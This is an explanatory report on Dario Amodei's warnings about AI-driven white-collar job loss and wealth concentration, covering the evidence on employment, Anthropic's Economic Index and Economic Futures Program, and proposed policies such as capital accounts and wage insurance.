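# Dario Amodei's proposals for managing AI-driven economic disruption

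## Why Amodei expects lasting job loss and concentrated wealth

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. He co-founded it after leaving OpenAI, where he was vice president of research. Since 2025 he has warned that AI may take over a large part of white-collar work, perhaps permanently, and may concentrate wealth enough to harm democracy. He has also proposed responses for companies and governments. He sets out most of his thinking in three essays: *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), on the good that AI could do; *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), on its dangers; and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), on what governments should do. Anthropic sells the technology he warns about, and when the January essay came out, Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), described the company's newest tools as the talk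 of Silicon Valley and of executive suites.

Amodei's argument concerns what he calls powerful AI, a system more capable than top human experts in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at once. He sums it up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he thought it might be one or two years away, and very probably no more than a few.

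### The forecast

Amodei gave his best-known forecast in a May 2025 interview with Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. He thought it quite possible that cancer would be cured, the economy would grow 10% a year and the budget would be balanced while a fifth of people were out of work. This combination would be historically unusual, because unemployment ordinarily rises in a recession, when output falls. Amodei expects it to rise during a boom, so growth alone would not fix it.

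In January 2026 he restated the jobs figure and clarified that he had not meant AI was already displacing workers on that scale. He said in one place that AI could "displace" half of these jobs and in another that it will "disrupt" them, though a disrupted job may survive in a changed form. He did not repeat the unemployment range, and his later statements contain no new figures. In June 2026 he wrote of a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss. On 7 December, EconoTimes reported in *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) his view that risks to employment might limit how fast the United States deploys AI.

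The earliest date in Amodei's original forecast has passed, and the latest is May 2030. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Anthropic's head of economics just explained…* (2026). It would have to more than double to reach the bottom of Amodei's range. Anthropic's own researchers, in *Labor market impacts*, found limited evidence of any effect on employment so far, though the junior share of the company's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to figures quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026).

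### What happened to the farmers

Amodei accepts that machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries without leaving most people idle, and he uses farming to explain why. Better plows made farmers faster at parts of their job, which raised their output and wages. Then threshing machines and seed drills took over whole parts of the job. Farmers did a shrinking share of the work, but each hour of their labor produced more. When machines do 90% of a job, a worker can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and so produce ten times as much with the same labor. Amodei connects this stage with Jevons' paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource, not less, once technology makes it more efficient. Finally, tractors and combine harvesters did nearly everything, and farm employment collapsed. The share of Americans living on farms fell from about 90% 250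 years ago to the low single digits today. Workers could move to factories and later to offices because farming had used only a few human abilities.

In the middle stage, if people still do a share *s* of a job, each worker's output can grow by a factor of 1/*s*, or tenfold when *s* is 10% and a hundredfold when it is 1%. Two things can end the benefit to workers. Customers may not want ten times as much, as with food, since people can eat only so much. Fewer workers are then needed, even though the job still can't be done without them. Or *s* may fall to zero, leaving workers no part of the job. Amodei's case rests on this second possibility. He says little about demand, although weak demand could eliminate jobs well before machines do everything.

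### Four reasons to expect a different outcome

Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course, and he gives four reasons.

One is the speed of AI progress. He writes that within two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. People and labor markets adapt more slowly. But he grants that speed alone only makes the transition more painful and does not stop employment from recovering afterwards. His argument for enduring displacement, meaning a lasting fall in the demand for human labor, therefore depends on more than speed.

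Amodei expects job loss to last mainly because of AI's cognitive breadth, which is why he describes it as a "general labor substitute for humans". Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so a graduate shut out of one field could normally try another, but not if AI enters all three at once. New kinds of jobs may not help either. Farmhands could move into factory work because the machines still needed people to run them, but an AI that matches people's general abilities would also be good at whatever new work the economy creates.

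He also thinks that AI is advancing from lower to higher levels of ability. Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong at coding, and he sees the same progression beginning in other office work. Workers can retrain out of a dying occupation, but they cannot easily change their general intellectual ability, and he fears that those with less of it could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". A milder precedent is what economists call skill-biased technological change. Computers raised the demand for skilled workers relative to others, and many economists think they widened the wage gap, though Amodei notes that this is disputed. His evidence for a stronger effect from AI comes mostly from coding, where progress has been unusually quick.

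The last reason is that AI companies work to remove their models' remaining weaknesses. Suppose a machine makes widgets but someone must still load the raw material, which takes 1% of the old effort. Workers can then keep their jobs by loading material for a hundred machines. With AI, by contrast, developers measure what each new model does badly, collect examples of those tasks and train the next model on them. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people thought this weakness was permanent, but it soon disappeared. If companies close every gap this way, *s* will fall toward zero.

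In a July 2026 essay, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, called AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged" and pointed out, as Lichtenberg reports, that no occupation in the US Labor Department's catalog of jobs has all of its tasks handled by Claude. People still have to direct the systems and catch their mistakes. This is compatible with Amodei's claim about where things are heading, but it shows that the final stage of the farming story had not yet arrived for any listed occupation. Supervision may also be harder to automate than work done with fingers, since the supervisor has to notice what the model got wrong.

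Economists had studied lasting job loss as a theoretical possibility before Amodei took it up. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) analyzed how increasingly intelligent machines could replace labor and push down wages until labor becomes economically redundant. Their model describes what would follow if machines became that capable, but it cannot predict when they will.

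### Slow adoption, physical work and the human touch

Amodei doubts that slow adoption by businesses, a common objection to his forecast, will delay job losses for long. He agrees that some businesses will need years to adopt AI, which is why his forecast extends to five years even though he expects powerful AI sooner. But he writes that companies are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that startups will either help slow firms use it or take their customers. Slow adoption would "merely buy us time". His timetable is short even among pessimists. Tawil, who sorted expert opinion for the Carnegie Endowment, describes "the alarmed" as those who expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labor over roughly a decade, and "the patient" as those who expect gradual change.

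Others expect people to move into physical work. Amodei answers that machines already do much of manufacturing and will soon do much of the driving, and that powerful AI would speed up the development of robots and then control them. He gives no date for this, so his argument is weaker here than for office work, where the systems already exist. He adds that even if the shock were confined to cognitive work, it would still be larger and faster than any before it.

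He is less sure about work that benefits from a human touch. He says many people find it easier to discuss personal problems with an AI than with a therapist, and that his sister, ill during a pregnancy, found Claude's bedside manner better than that of her doctors and nurses. Her experience shows that not everyone prefers a human. *What Will Remain for People to Do*, a paper from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes such preferences from moral limits, which apply to tasks where people think a human must exercise the judgment. Amodei's examples do not address those tasks, since a defendant could admire an AI's manner and still want a human judge. But he also questions whether such tasks can employ nearly everyone, and that objection does apply, because the number of judges is limited.

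### Comparative advantage

Economists' most insistent objection is based on comparative advantage, the principle that a less productive party can still gain from trade by doing the work where its relative disadvantage is smallest. An example with invented numbers illustrates the principle and its limits.

Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 100 market analyses or 20 tax returns, while a person can produce 1 analysis or 2 returns in an hour. The AI is better at both. But in the time each spends on one return, the AI could produce five analyses and the person only half of one. So the person should do tax returns.

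A person's pay depends on what the machine could earn doing other work. Suppose an hour of computing earns $1,000 by producing analyses that sell for $10 each. The same hour could produce 20 tax returns, so the machine's owner will not switch to returns for less than $50 apiece. A person who works ten times slower than the machine can therefore charge just under $50 per return and earn almost $100 an hour. Now suppose companies build so many datacenters that an hour of computing costs only $2.

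| | Computing is scarce | Computing is plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one hour of computing | $1,000 | $2 |
| AI's price for one tax return | $50 | $0.10 |
| Most that a person can earn in an hour | $100 | $0.20 |

The person's comparative advantage is the same in both columns, and the wage has all but disappeared in one of them. In general, what AI charges for a task sets a ceiling on what a person can earn at it:

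human hourly wage ≤ price of an hour of computing × (human output per hour ÷ AI output per hour)

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task, but still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs. He argues that because computing power is finite, its owners will put it to the most valuable uses first and leave other work to people, as in the left-hand column. The economist Tyler Cowen argues similarly in *Human life in a post-AGI world* that many jobs will still require humans, comparative advantage will operate, and people will have more leisure, though he also asks "across what time horizon?"

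Amodei replies that the logic starts to break down if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, because even tiny transaction costs could then make the trade pointless, and wages could be very low regardless. His stress on productivity is only partly right. If the AI in the example were a hundred times faster at both tasks and an analysis still sold for $10, an hour of computing would earn $100,000 and the AI could produce 2,000 returns in that hour. Its price per return would still be $50, so the ceiling on the wage would not change. Greater productivity hurts the worker in other ways. With so many more analyses available, they would be unlikely to keep selling for $10 each, and the value of computing time would fall with their price. The faster AI also needs less than two seconds for a tax return, so if briefing a person and checking the result takes longer than that, its owner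 will do without the person.

Smith's case also has a gap, because computing can be finite and still cheap, and nothing in the theory keeps its price high enough for people to live on the wages the ceiling allows. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum made the point harshly in the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*: if the resources that sustain a person would produce more when spent on AI, humans have a comparative advantage "only in theory". The economists' argument is therefore good evidence that people would still have useful work, which Amodei grants, but poor evidence that the work would pay a living wage. That depends on whether demand for computing keeps exceeding supply, and Amodei estimates neither.

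### How his emphasis moved

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei put the optimistic half of this argument first. In the passage that societas.online quotes, he wrote that comparative advantage would "continue to keep humans relevant" and raise their productivity. He expected the remaining 10% of jobs to expand and keep people employed, but added that in the long run AI would become too capable and too cheap for this to last. In May 2025 he made that warning his main point and gave a number and a date for it.

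In May 2026, Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10% and becomes about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg sees this as a partial retreat, followed by a return to alarm in June. But Amodei also made the 90% argument in his essays of 2024 and January 2026, where he described this as a stage on the way to fuller automation. He emphasizes different stages at different times. Lichtenberg also objects that the remaining 10% takes time to expand, which is harder to answer because Amodei keeps saying that AI will not allow much time.

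In his June essay, Amodei is less confident than he was in January that job loss will persist, but he suggests it could last longer. In January he said he would bet strongly against a normal recovery. In June he saw a "decent possibility" of enduring job loss, which might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He added that such a loss would be dangerous, that everyone should try to prevent it, and that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom".

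In September 2026, Anthropic's economists published a model of this uncertainty alongside the interactive page *What will our economic future look like?*. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI matters about as much as the internet did. In the middle one, AI performs half of all knowledge work by 2030, according to Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The most extreme has no historical precedent. Axios noted in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the strongest growth comes with the greatest disruption for white-collar workers, a combination Amodei described in 2025. The economists present this outcome as one of several possible paths.

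### Wealth and political leverage

Amodei treats concentrated wealth as a danger separate from unemployment. A country could support everyone who lost a job and still let a few very rich people steer its government.

Amodei measures today's concentration of wealth against the fortune of John D. Rockefeller, the richest industrialist of America's Gilded Age, which came to about 2% of US GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Amodei put Elon Musk's wealth in January 2026 at roughly $700 billion, before most of AI's economic effect. He concedes that the ratio compares unlike things, since a fortune is a stock and GDP is a yearly flow. It roughly indicates one person's weight in the economy and does not mean that Rockefeller owned 2% of the country.

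He then imagines AI companies, chip makers and perhaps the firms that build on them generating about $3 trillion in revenue a year, with a value of about $30 trillion. A footnote derives the revenue from the world's labor, which is worth some $60 trillion a year. A company that supplied labor at 20% of the human cost, with a quarter of the market, would take in $3 trillion. At a valuation of ten times revenue, a founder with 5% of that company would own $1.5 trillion. These are large assumptions. If many companies sold similar models, competition would push prices down and much of the gain would go to customers instead of founders. AI sold at a fifth of the human cost would also limit wages, because a person competing on the same task could earn at most a fifth of today's pay.

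The political argument goes back to the Axios interview, where Amodei said that democracy's balance of power depends on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value". A government that needs its people to run the economy has to take some account of them. In January he wrote that if AI does the work, people may lose that leverage and the implicit social contract may break down. He worries that this has begun. Spending on datacenters already makes up a substantial part of US growth, which ties the government's interests to those of the technology companies. He sees the result in the companies' reluctance to criticize the government and the government's hostility to regulating AI.

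Amodei does not defend the premise at length, and it is open to question. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work but have great influence in elections. However, the state still needs the taxes and labor of the working population around them. Amodei is asking what happens when the state needs hardly anyone's, which no modern democracy has experienced. He does not object to people getting rich, and accepts that large rewards normally encourage growth. But he argues that in an economy growing by 10 to 20% a year, with single fortunes equal to a noticeable share of GDP, a lack of innovation is a smaller worry than concentrated wealth. By June he was describing an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting".

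### The charge of marketing

A claim that AI can do the work of half of all junior office staff alarms those workers but appeals to their employers, who are Anthropic's customers. Axios pointed out that Amodei gave his 2025 interview after a day on stage promoting Claude. Amodei himself acknowledged that critics tell AI companies they are "just hyping it up", and he replied that skeptics should ask what happens if the warnings are right. He admitted the contradiction in his position but thought workers would be a little better off for hearing the warning. Quartz was unimpressed by the January essay, calling it a warning from "a podium built out of venture capital".

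In June 2026 Amodei "completely" rejected a different complaint, from within his own industry, that AI has an image problem and needs "better marketing". He wrote that people worry about AI because the risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them.

None of these answers disproves a commercial motive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the essay was "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier statements, but that could be true whether Amodei was sincere or repeating a sales pitch. Two facts count against the charge. Amodei has called for taxes on AI companies, including his own. And McCrory, his head of economics, said publicly in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year, which would undercut an attempt to sell fear. Amodei's company may now have a commercial incentive to play down disruption.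 In June 2026 the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng) relayed a Business Insider report that AI executives, including Amodei, were talking less about disruption and more about shared gains as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public.

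## Measuring AI's effect on work: the Economic Index and the Economic Futures Program

Amodei puts measurement first among his remedies because a government that cannot track job displacement as it happens will struggle to respond well. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he complained that official statistics lack detailed, frequent data on which companies and industries are adopting AI. He thinks the damage could come within one to five years, so a survey published a year late would miss much of the period in which policy could help. He asked for better data again in June 2026, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*.

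Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) calls for more investment in statistical agencies, steady funding for surveys about AI, and rules requiring AI developers and other firms to report how they deploy AI and what happens to their workers. Anthropic would accept these rules for itself. It also wants a small government unit to track AI in each sector of the economy, stress-test the institutions that would have to absorb a shock, and flag early signs of trouble. It cites as a precedent the Council of Economic Advisers, which the United States created to manage the transition after the Second World War. Anthropic does not specify how often companies would report or what would happen to those that refused.

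### One conversation, step by step

The Economic Index is Anthropic's contribution to the data on AI's effect on work. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) pointed out when the first edition appeared that only AI companies can directly see what people do with their tools.

An invented example shows how the Index works. The owner of a garden center pastes notes about a spring sale into Claude and asks it to write an email to customers. She reads the draft, asks for a friendlier version and sends it.

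1. **Sampling.** Her conversation has to fall into Anthropic's sample. Earlier editions drew on seven days of use at a time, and the January 2026 edition covered 2 million conversations, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Anthropic now samples a slice of conversations every day.
2. **Classification.** Claude reads the anonymized transcript and answers a fixed set of questions about it. Was this for work, study or private life? What did the conversation produce? How much did the user leave to Claude's judgment, on a scale from 1 to 5? Here the answers might be work, an email, and 2.
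3. **Matching.** Anthropic looks for the closest task in O*NET, the Labor Department's catalog of jobs, which lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. Writing to customers about a sale might fall under marketing, so the conversation counts toward a marketing occupation even though the user runs a shop.
4. **Automation or augmentation.** The owner gave an instruction and then asked for a change. Anthropic calls this a feedback loop and counts it as automation, along with single commands such as "translate this document". If she had written the email herself and asked Claude to check it, the conversation would have counted as augmentation, which means working with the model instead of handing the task over.
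5. **Aggregation.** Anthropic adds the result to thousands of others and publishes the totals.

So "automation" in the Index describes how someone used Claude for one task. The owner still decided to hold the sale, judged the draft and sent the email, and nobody lost a job.

### From chatting to delegating

The balance between automation and augmentation has moved back and forth since the first edition. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation had risen five percentage points since the previous edition and automation had fallen four, which gives this series for conversations on Claude's consumer service:

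| Edition | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 57% | 43% |
| September 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| January 2026 | 52% | 45% |

The later rows do not add up to 100% because some conversations fit neither description. Business customers who connect Claude to their own software delegate far more, with automation patterns making up 77% of their use, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025). The overall share of automation therefore depends heavily on which product Anthropic counts, and the table alone cannot show whether people are handing over more of the world's work to AI.

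The newest edition, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, gives no overall split in its main text, but it does compare chat with agents, which can work alone for hours. On the five-point scale, users of the coding agent Claude Code left 0.37 points more to the model's judgment than users of chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of this gap came from people delegating more within the same kind of task. For example, a typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while a typical Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. The gap persisted when Anthropic compared people using the same model, so switching products can raise automation even if the model doesn't improve.

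Most conversations in the June data produced something definite, such as an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). Personal matters made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and almost half at weekends. Work conversations that matched occupations in the best-paid third used about twice as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, as those that matched the worst-paid third. Claude wrote more in the better-paid group, but users also took more turns. Anthropic sees this as a sign that AI is assisting well-paid workers more than displacing them. But the comparison leaves out Claude Code, where a single prompt can replace those turns, so it may miss the cases where users delegate most fully.

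The same edition includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, yet only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own jobs, slightly below the normal rate of job loss in the United States. Over a third, however, gave a junior colleague more than a 60% chance of losing their job. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects, though Anthropic could not rule out that enthusiasts simply delegate more.

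### What the Index misses

The Index covers only one company's users, who are not typical of American workers. About 30% of the survey's respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. A change in the Index can therefore reflect a change in Claude's customers rather than in how the economy as a whole uses AI. Anthropic concedes that one company's data "cannot tell the whole story".

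Matching by task also doesn't show who is doing the work. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other things. If the garden center's owner used to pay a freelancer to write her emails, the Index would record a marketing task but not the freelancer's lost income. The classification is also uncertain, and Anthropic expects it to "remain a moving target" as AI systems increasingly interact with one another.

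The Index is also less timely than Amodei's argument requires. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard still listed its last update as 26 June.

### The evidence on jobs

To connect usage with employment, McCrory and his Anthropic colleague Maxim Massenkoff created a measure called observed exposure for *Labor market impacts* (2026). They took the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up and checked which ones people were already doing with Claude at work. Automated use gets full weight and augmentation half, and each task counts in proportion to the working time it takes:

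observed exposure = share of time on automated tasks + ½ × share of time on augmented tasks

A job would score 55% if 40% of its time went to automated tasks, 30% to augmented tasks and 30% to tasks that don't involve Claude. Computer programmers scored 75% and data entry clerks 67%. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had jobs with no measurable exposure. Even in computing and mathematics, where AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, Claude covered only 33%.

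Massenkoff and McCrory then used the US government's household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with no exposure. The gap had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%, but it could miss a slow decline. Similarly, *AI and Jobs* (2025), an earlier study by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, shows that unemployment rose by 0.30 points among the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, less than the 0.94-point rise among the least exposed.

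Young workers may be faring worse. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen 14% from its 2022 level, while the rate for older workers had not fallen. The result was barely statistically significant, and TechInformed noted that Anthropic had to correct the chart behind it because the labels for the two groups were reversed. Unemployment figures can miss this harm because a graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation for the survey to record.

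Payroll records offer a better view. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found from ADP payroll data that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6 to 16%, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. They controlled for shocks to individual firms, so a bad year at a few large employers does not explain the result. In August 2026 they reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Both this gap and the absence of widespread displacement matter for Amodei's forecast.

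Research from other countries is mixed. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, perhaps a weak economy, caused much of the decline. The American and French studies found a larger fall in exposed jobs, so AI is a plausible cause there, but none of this research shows the general loss of white-collar work that Amodei expects.

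For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 American companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reported that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of those hiring less expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed, and about a third were not replacing people who resigned. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90%. Contractors were affected first, especially those abroad, whom American employment statistics would not count (Faisal, 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*). Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so the proportions do not describe American business in general.

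### Why AI can improve faster than jobs disappear

These modest effects on employment coincided with a steep rise in what AI can do. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, measures how often evaluators judge AI agents' work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

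A success rate of 41.3% still leaves most projects below the professional standard, and someone has to work out which ones. Checking takes time even at Anthropic, which uses AI heavily and where human attention had become the scarce resource by August. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's interactive agents were by then working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything those agents wrote.

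Laws, specialized software and the need for a human check can also delay the use of AI for tasks it is able to perform. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorizing prescription refills, which a language model could in theory speed up, though they had not seen Claude do this task.

AI's effect on a job also depends on how its abilities are spread across the tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Menaka Hampole and colleagues found that higher average exposure to AI reduces demand for an occupation, but that concentrating the exposure in a few tasks offsets some of the loss. For example, if AI can do half the work in a job by handling all of the paperwork and none of the client meetings, the worker can hold more meetings, but if it does half of every task, the worker has no obvious task to shift to.

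Arithmetic explains part of the lag between hiring and total employment. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and 120 leave and are replaced each year. If it cuts hiring by a third, it hires 80 people and ends the year with 960 employees. Applicants find a third fewer openings, but headcount has fallen by only 4%. This fits the French pattern, and the fall in headcount can grow if the company keeps hiring at the lower rate. The employment figures for 2026 are therefore weak evidence against a forecast that runs to 2030, though the benchmark also offers little support for the forecast because it does not measure how employers will respond. In their September scenarios, Anthropic's economists have users enter separately how capable they expect AI to become and how widely they expect the economy to use it.

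### The Economic Futures Program

Measurement can show that young people are struggling to find work, but not what would help them. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that "publishing data alone is not enough" when it launched the Economic Futures Program in June 2025. The program supports outside research, holds events where researchers and policymakers discuss proposals, and expands the Economic Index to track AI use over time.

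Anthropic's Economic Futures Program began by offering economists grants of $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in credits for using Claude, and asking them to present findings within six months. Anthropic also planned symposia with Georgetown University in Washington and the London School of Economics, inviting short proposals that a government or organization could adopt within 18 months. Some of the proposals concerned taxes on AI. Anthropic committed $10 million to the program in 2025.

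In June 2026 the company announced much larger sums: $200 million for a research fund and $150 million for a fellowship program. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published in July, sets most grants at $5 million to $30 million, with none below $1 million. At the usual size, the fund would cover roughly 7 to 40 projects. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply, but individuals cannot apply on their own. Anthropic says it found many small grants hard to manage and expects large ones to achieve more. The agenda invites applications but announces no awards.

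The fund has five priorities:

- how employers introduce AI, and how this affects their workers
- retraining and finding new work
- income support for displaced people
- giving workers a financial stake in AI's growth
- public investment, including jobs in schools, libraries and community health

Several of the suggested projects would address gaps in the evidence on jobs. One would test whether apprenticeships or mentoring can build expertise once AI has taken over the tasks that juniors used to learn from. Another would randomly assign different AI systems to teams and compare systems that workers helped design with those imposed by management. Random assignment would separate AI's effect from everything else happening in a company, which the employment studies struggle to do. Anthropic also proposes a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand a promising training program to see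 whether it still works at scale. Such experiments may take years, so the company wants researchers to publish findings along the way.

### A company studying its own effects

Anthropic has a financial interest in what this research finds. When it reported that its employees were writing more code and closing more sales with AI agents, it was expected to list its shares within weeks. In the Guardian, outside researchers questioned Anthropic's motives and the report's framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026).

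Anthropic could gain from either alarming or reassuring findings, so readers cannot tell from a finding's direction whether the company's conflict of interest influenced it. It matters more whether outsiders can check the work.

Outside researchers can check some of this work. Massenkoff and McCrory's employment figures come from a public survey, which other economists can analyze. Anthropic also releases data from the Index, and its *Societal Impacts* team offers a dataset for independent research on how people use Claude. The classification is harder to verify, because Claude labels its own conversations and privacy rules prevent outsiders from reading the transcripts to check the labels.

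The fund has a different problem, which is that Anthropic chooses the questions. Its suggested projects include comparisons of taxes on AI, which could cost the company money. None of them tests whether a slower rollout of AI would protect workers, although Anthropic says in its policy framework that governments may need to manage the pace of displacement if disruption becomes severe. Researchers may propose other topics, but Anthropic does not explain in the agenda who will choose the winners. An independent selection panel and a guarantee that grantees can publish unwelcome results would make the fund easier to trust. For the usage data, the best remedy is the reporting duty that Anthropic has requested, provided that a public agency decides what companies must disclose and can compare Claude with its rivals.

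## Helping displaced workers: income, jobs and meaning

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that any response to job displacement has to meet people's need for an income and their need for meaning, purpose and agency. He called the second need "ultimately more important" but doubted that governments could meet it directly, because it depends on what people think a good life is. Policy can give society time to work that out by slowing job loss and supporting the people it affects.

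Amodei's essay lists the policies in a few lines. He would "readily accept" their costs and inefficiencies because he expects AI's productivity gains to offset them. Anthropic filled in the details in its Economic Policy Framework, which it released alongside the essay. The company based its recommendations on AI that already existed or that it expected within about a year, so they don't cover everything Amodei thinks powerful AI could do.

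### The three tiers

Anthropic matches its proposals to the US unemployment rate:

| Tier | Unemployment | Main responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, training |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, relief for people it misses, rules on the pace of displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, with new taxes to pay for it |

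The United States was in Tier 1 in June 2026, with unemployment at 4.2%. Anthropic does not say which past peak in unemployment marks the start of Tier 3. The rate briefly reached 14.8% in April 2020 and was about 25% in 1933. If the 1933 peak is the threshold, the 10 to 20% unemployment that Amodei forecast in 2025 would fall entirely within Tier 2. If the 2020 peak is the threshold, the upper part of that range would fall in Tier 3.

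The main Tier 1 proposal is to give every American a capital account, an investment account that would let them share in economic growth before any job losses. The federal government already opens such accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend them first to young adults starting work and people in the most exposed occupations, then to all other working-age adults. Holders could withdraw money to retrain or move. Shares in AI companies could help fund the accounts. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would not cushion near-term job losses. At 7% a year, a deposit of $1,000 would grow to about $2,000 in ten years and $7,600 in thirty, but someone who lost a job after two years would have less than $1,150.

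### Wage insurance

Wage insurance helps people who can find another job, but only at lower pay. Take a bookkeeper who earned $60,000 until her employer gave the work to AI, and whose best offer is now $40,000. Her income with wage insurance would be:

income = new salary + share of the gap covered × (old salary − new salary)

Amodei describes a scheme that covers the whole gap between a worker's old and new pay. If a bookkeeper's pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000, the scheme would bring her income back to $60,000. Anthropic wants to limit both the amount and the duration of the payments. An existing American scheme, for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade, covered half the gap, up to a total of $10,000 over two years. Under those rules, a bookkeeper of that age would have $50,000 in the first year and $40,000 after that, because she would have used up her allowance.

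The share covered also affects how hard she looks for better work. If she finds a job at $50,000 instead, half coverage leaves her with $55,000, so she still gains by taking the better job. Full coverage brings her to $60,000 either way, so she has no financial reason to prefer the better job until the payments stop. Amodei mainly worries about the opposite risk, that people will hold out for their old kind of job while it disappears. He wants the payments to make starting over in a new career less painful.

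*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, studies the trade scheme by comparing workers on either side of its age limit. According to Anthropic's summary, wage insurance raised employment enough to pay for itself through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the bookkeeper would otherwise draw $500 a week in benefits and pays 20% tax on her new salary. The government then gains about $650 for each week she returns to work early, so she would have to return about 15 weeks sooner to pay for a $10,000 supplement. If the supplement covered the full $20,000 gap for a year, she would have to return about 31 weeks sooner, but most states stop paying regular benefits after 26 weeks. This estimate leaves out any lasting improvement in her earnings, but it suggests that the American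 result does not carry over to the more generous version Amodei describes.

Anthropic calls the evidence from Canada and Germany "less encouraging". In the Canadian experiment, displaced workers could receive 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. This had only a small effect on how many did so. All of these schemes operated in economies where employers still wanted workers for other jobs. If AI reduces demand for workers in many occupations at once, the bookkeeper may not get the $40,000 job offer, and wage insurance pays nothing to someone without a new job.

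### Keeping jobs and finding new ones

Anthropic's proposed retention credits would give several years of tax cuts to companies that adopt AI and move the affected staff into substantially different roles. Officials would have to decide which roles were different enough, and they could not easily tell whether a company would have kept the staff without the credit. Anthropic acknowledges that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud.

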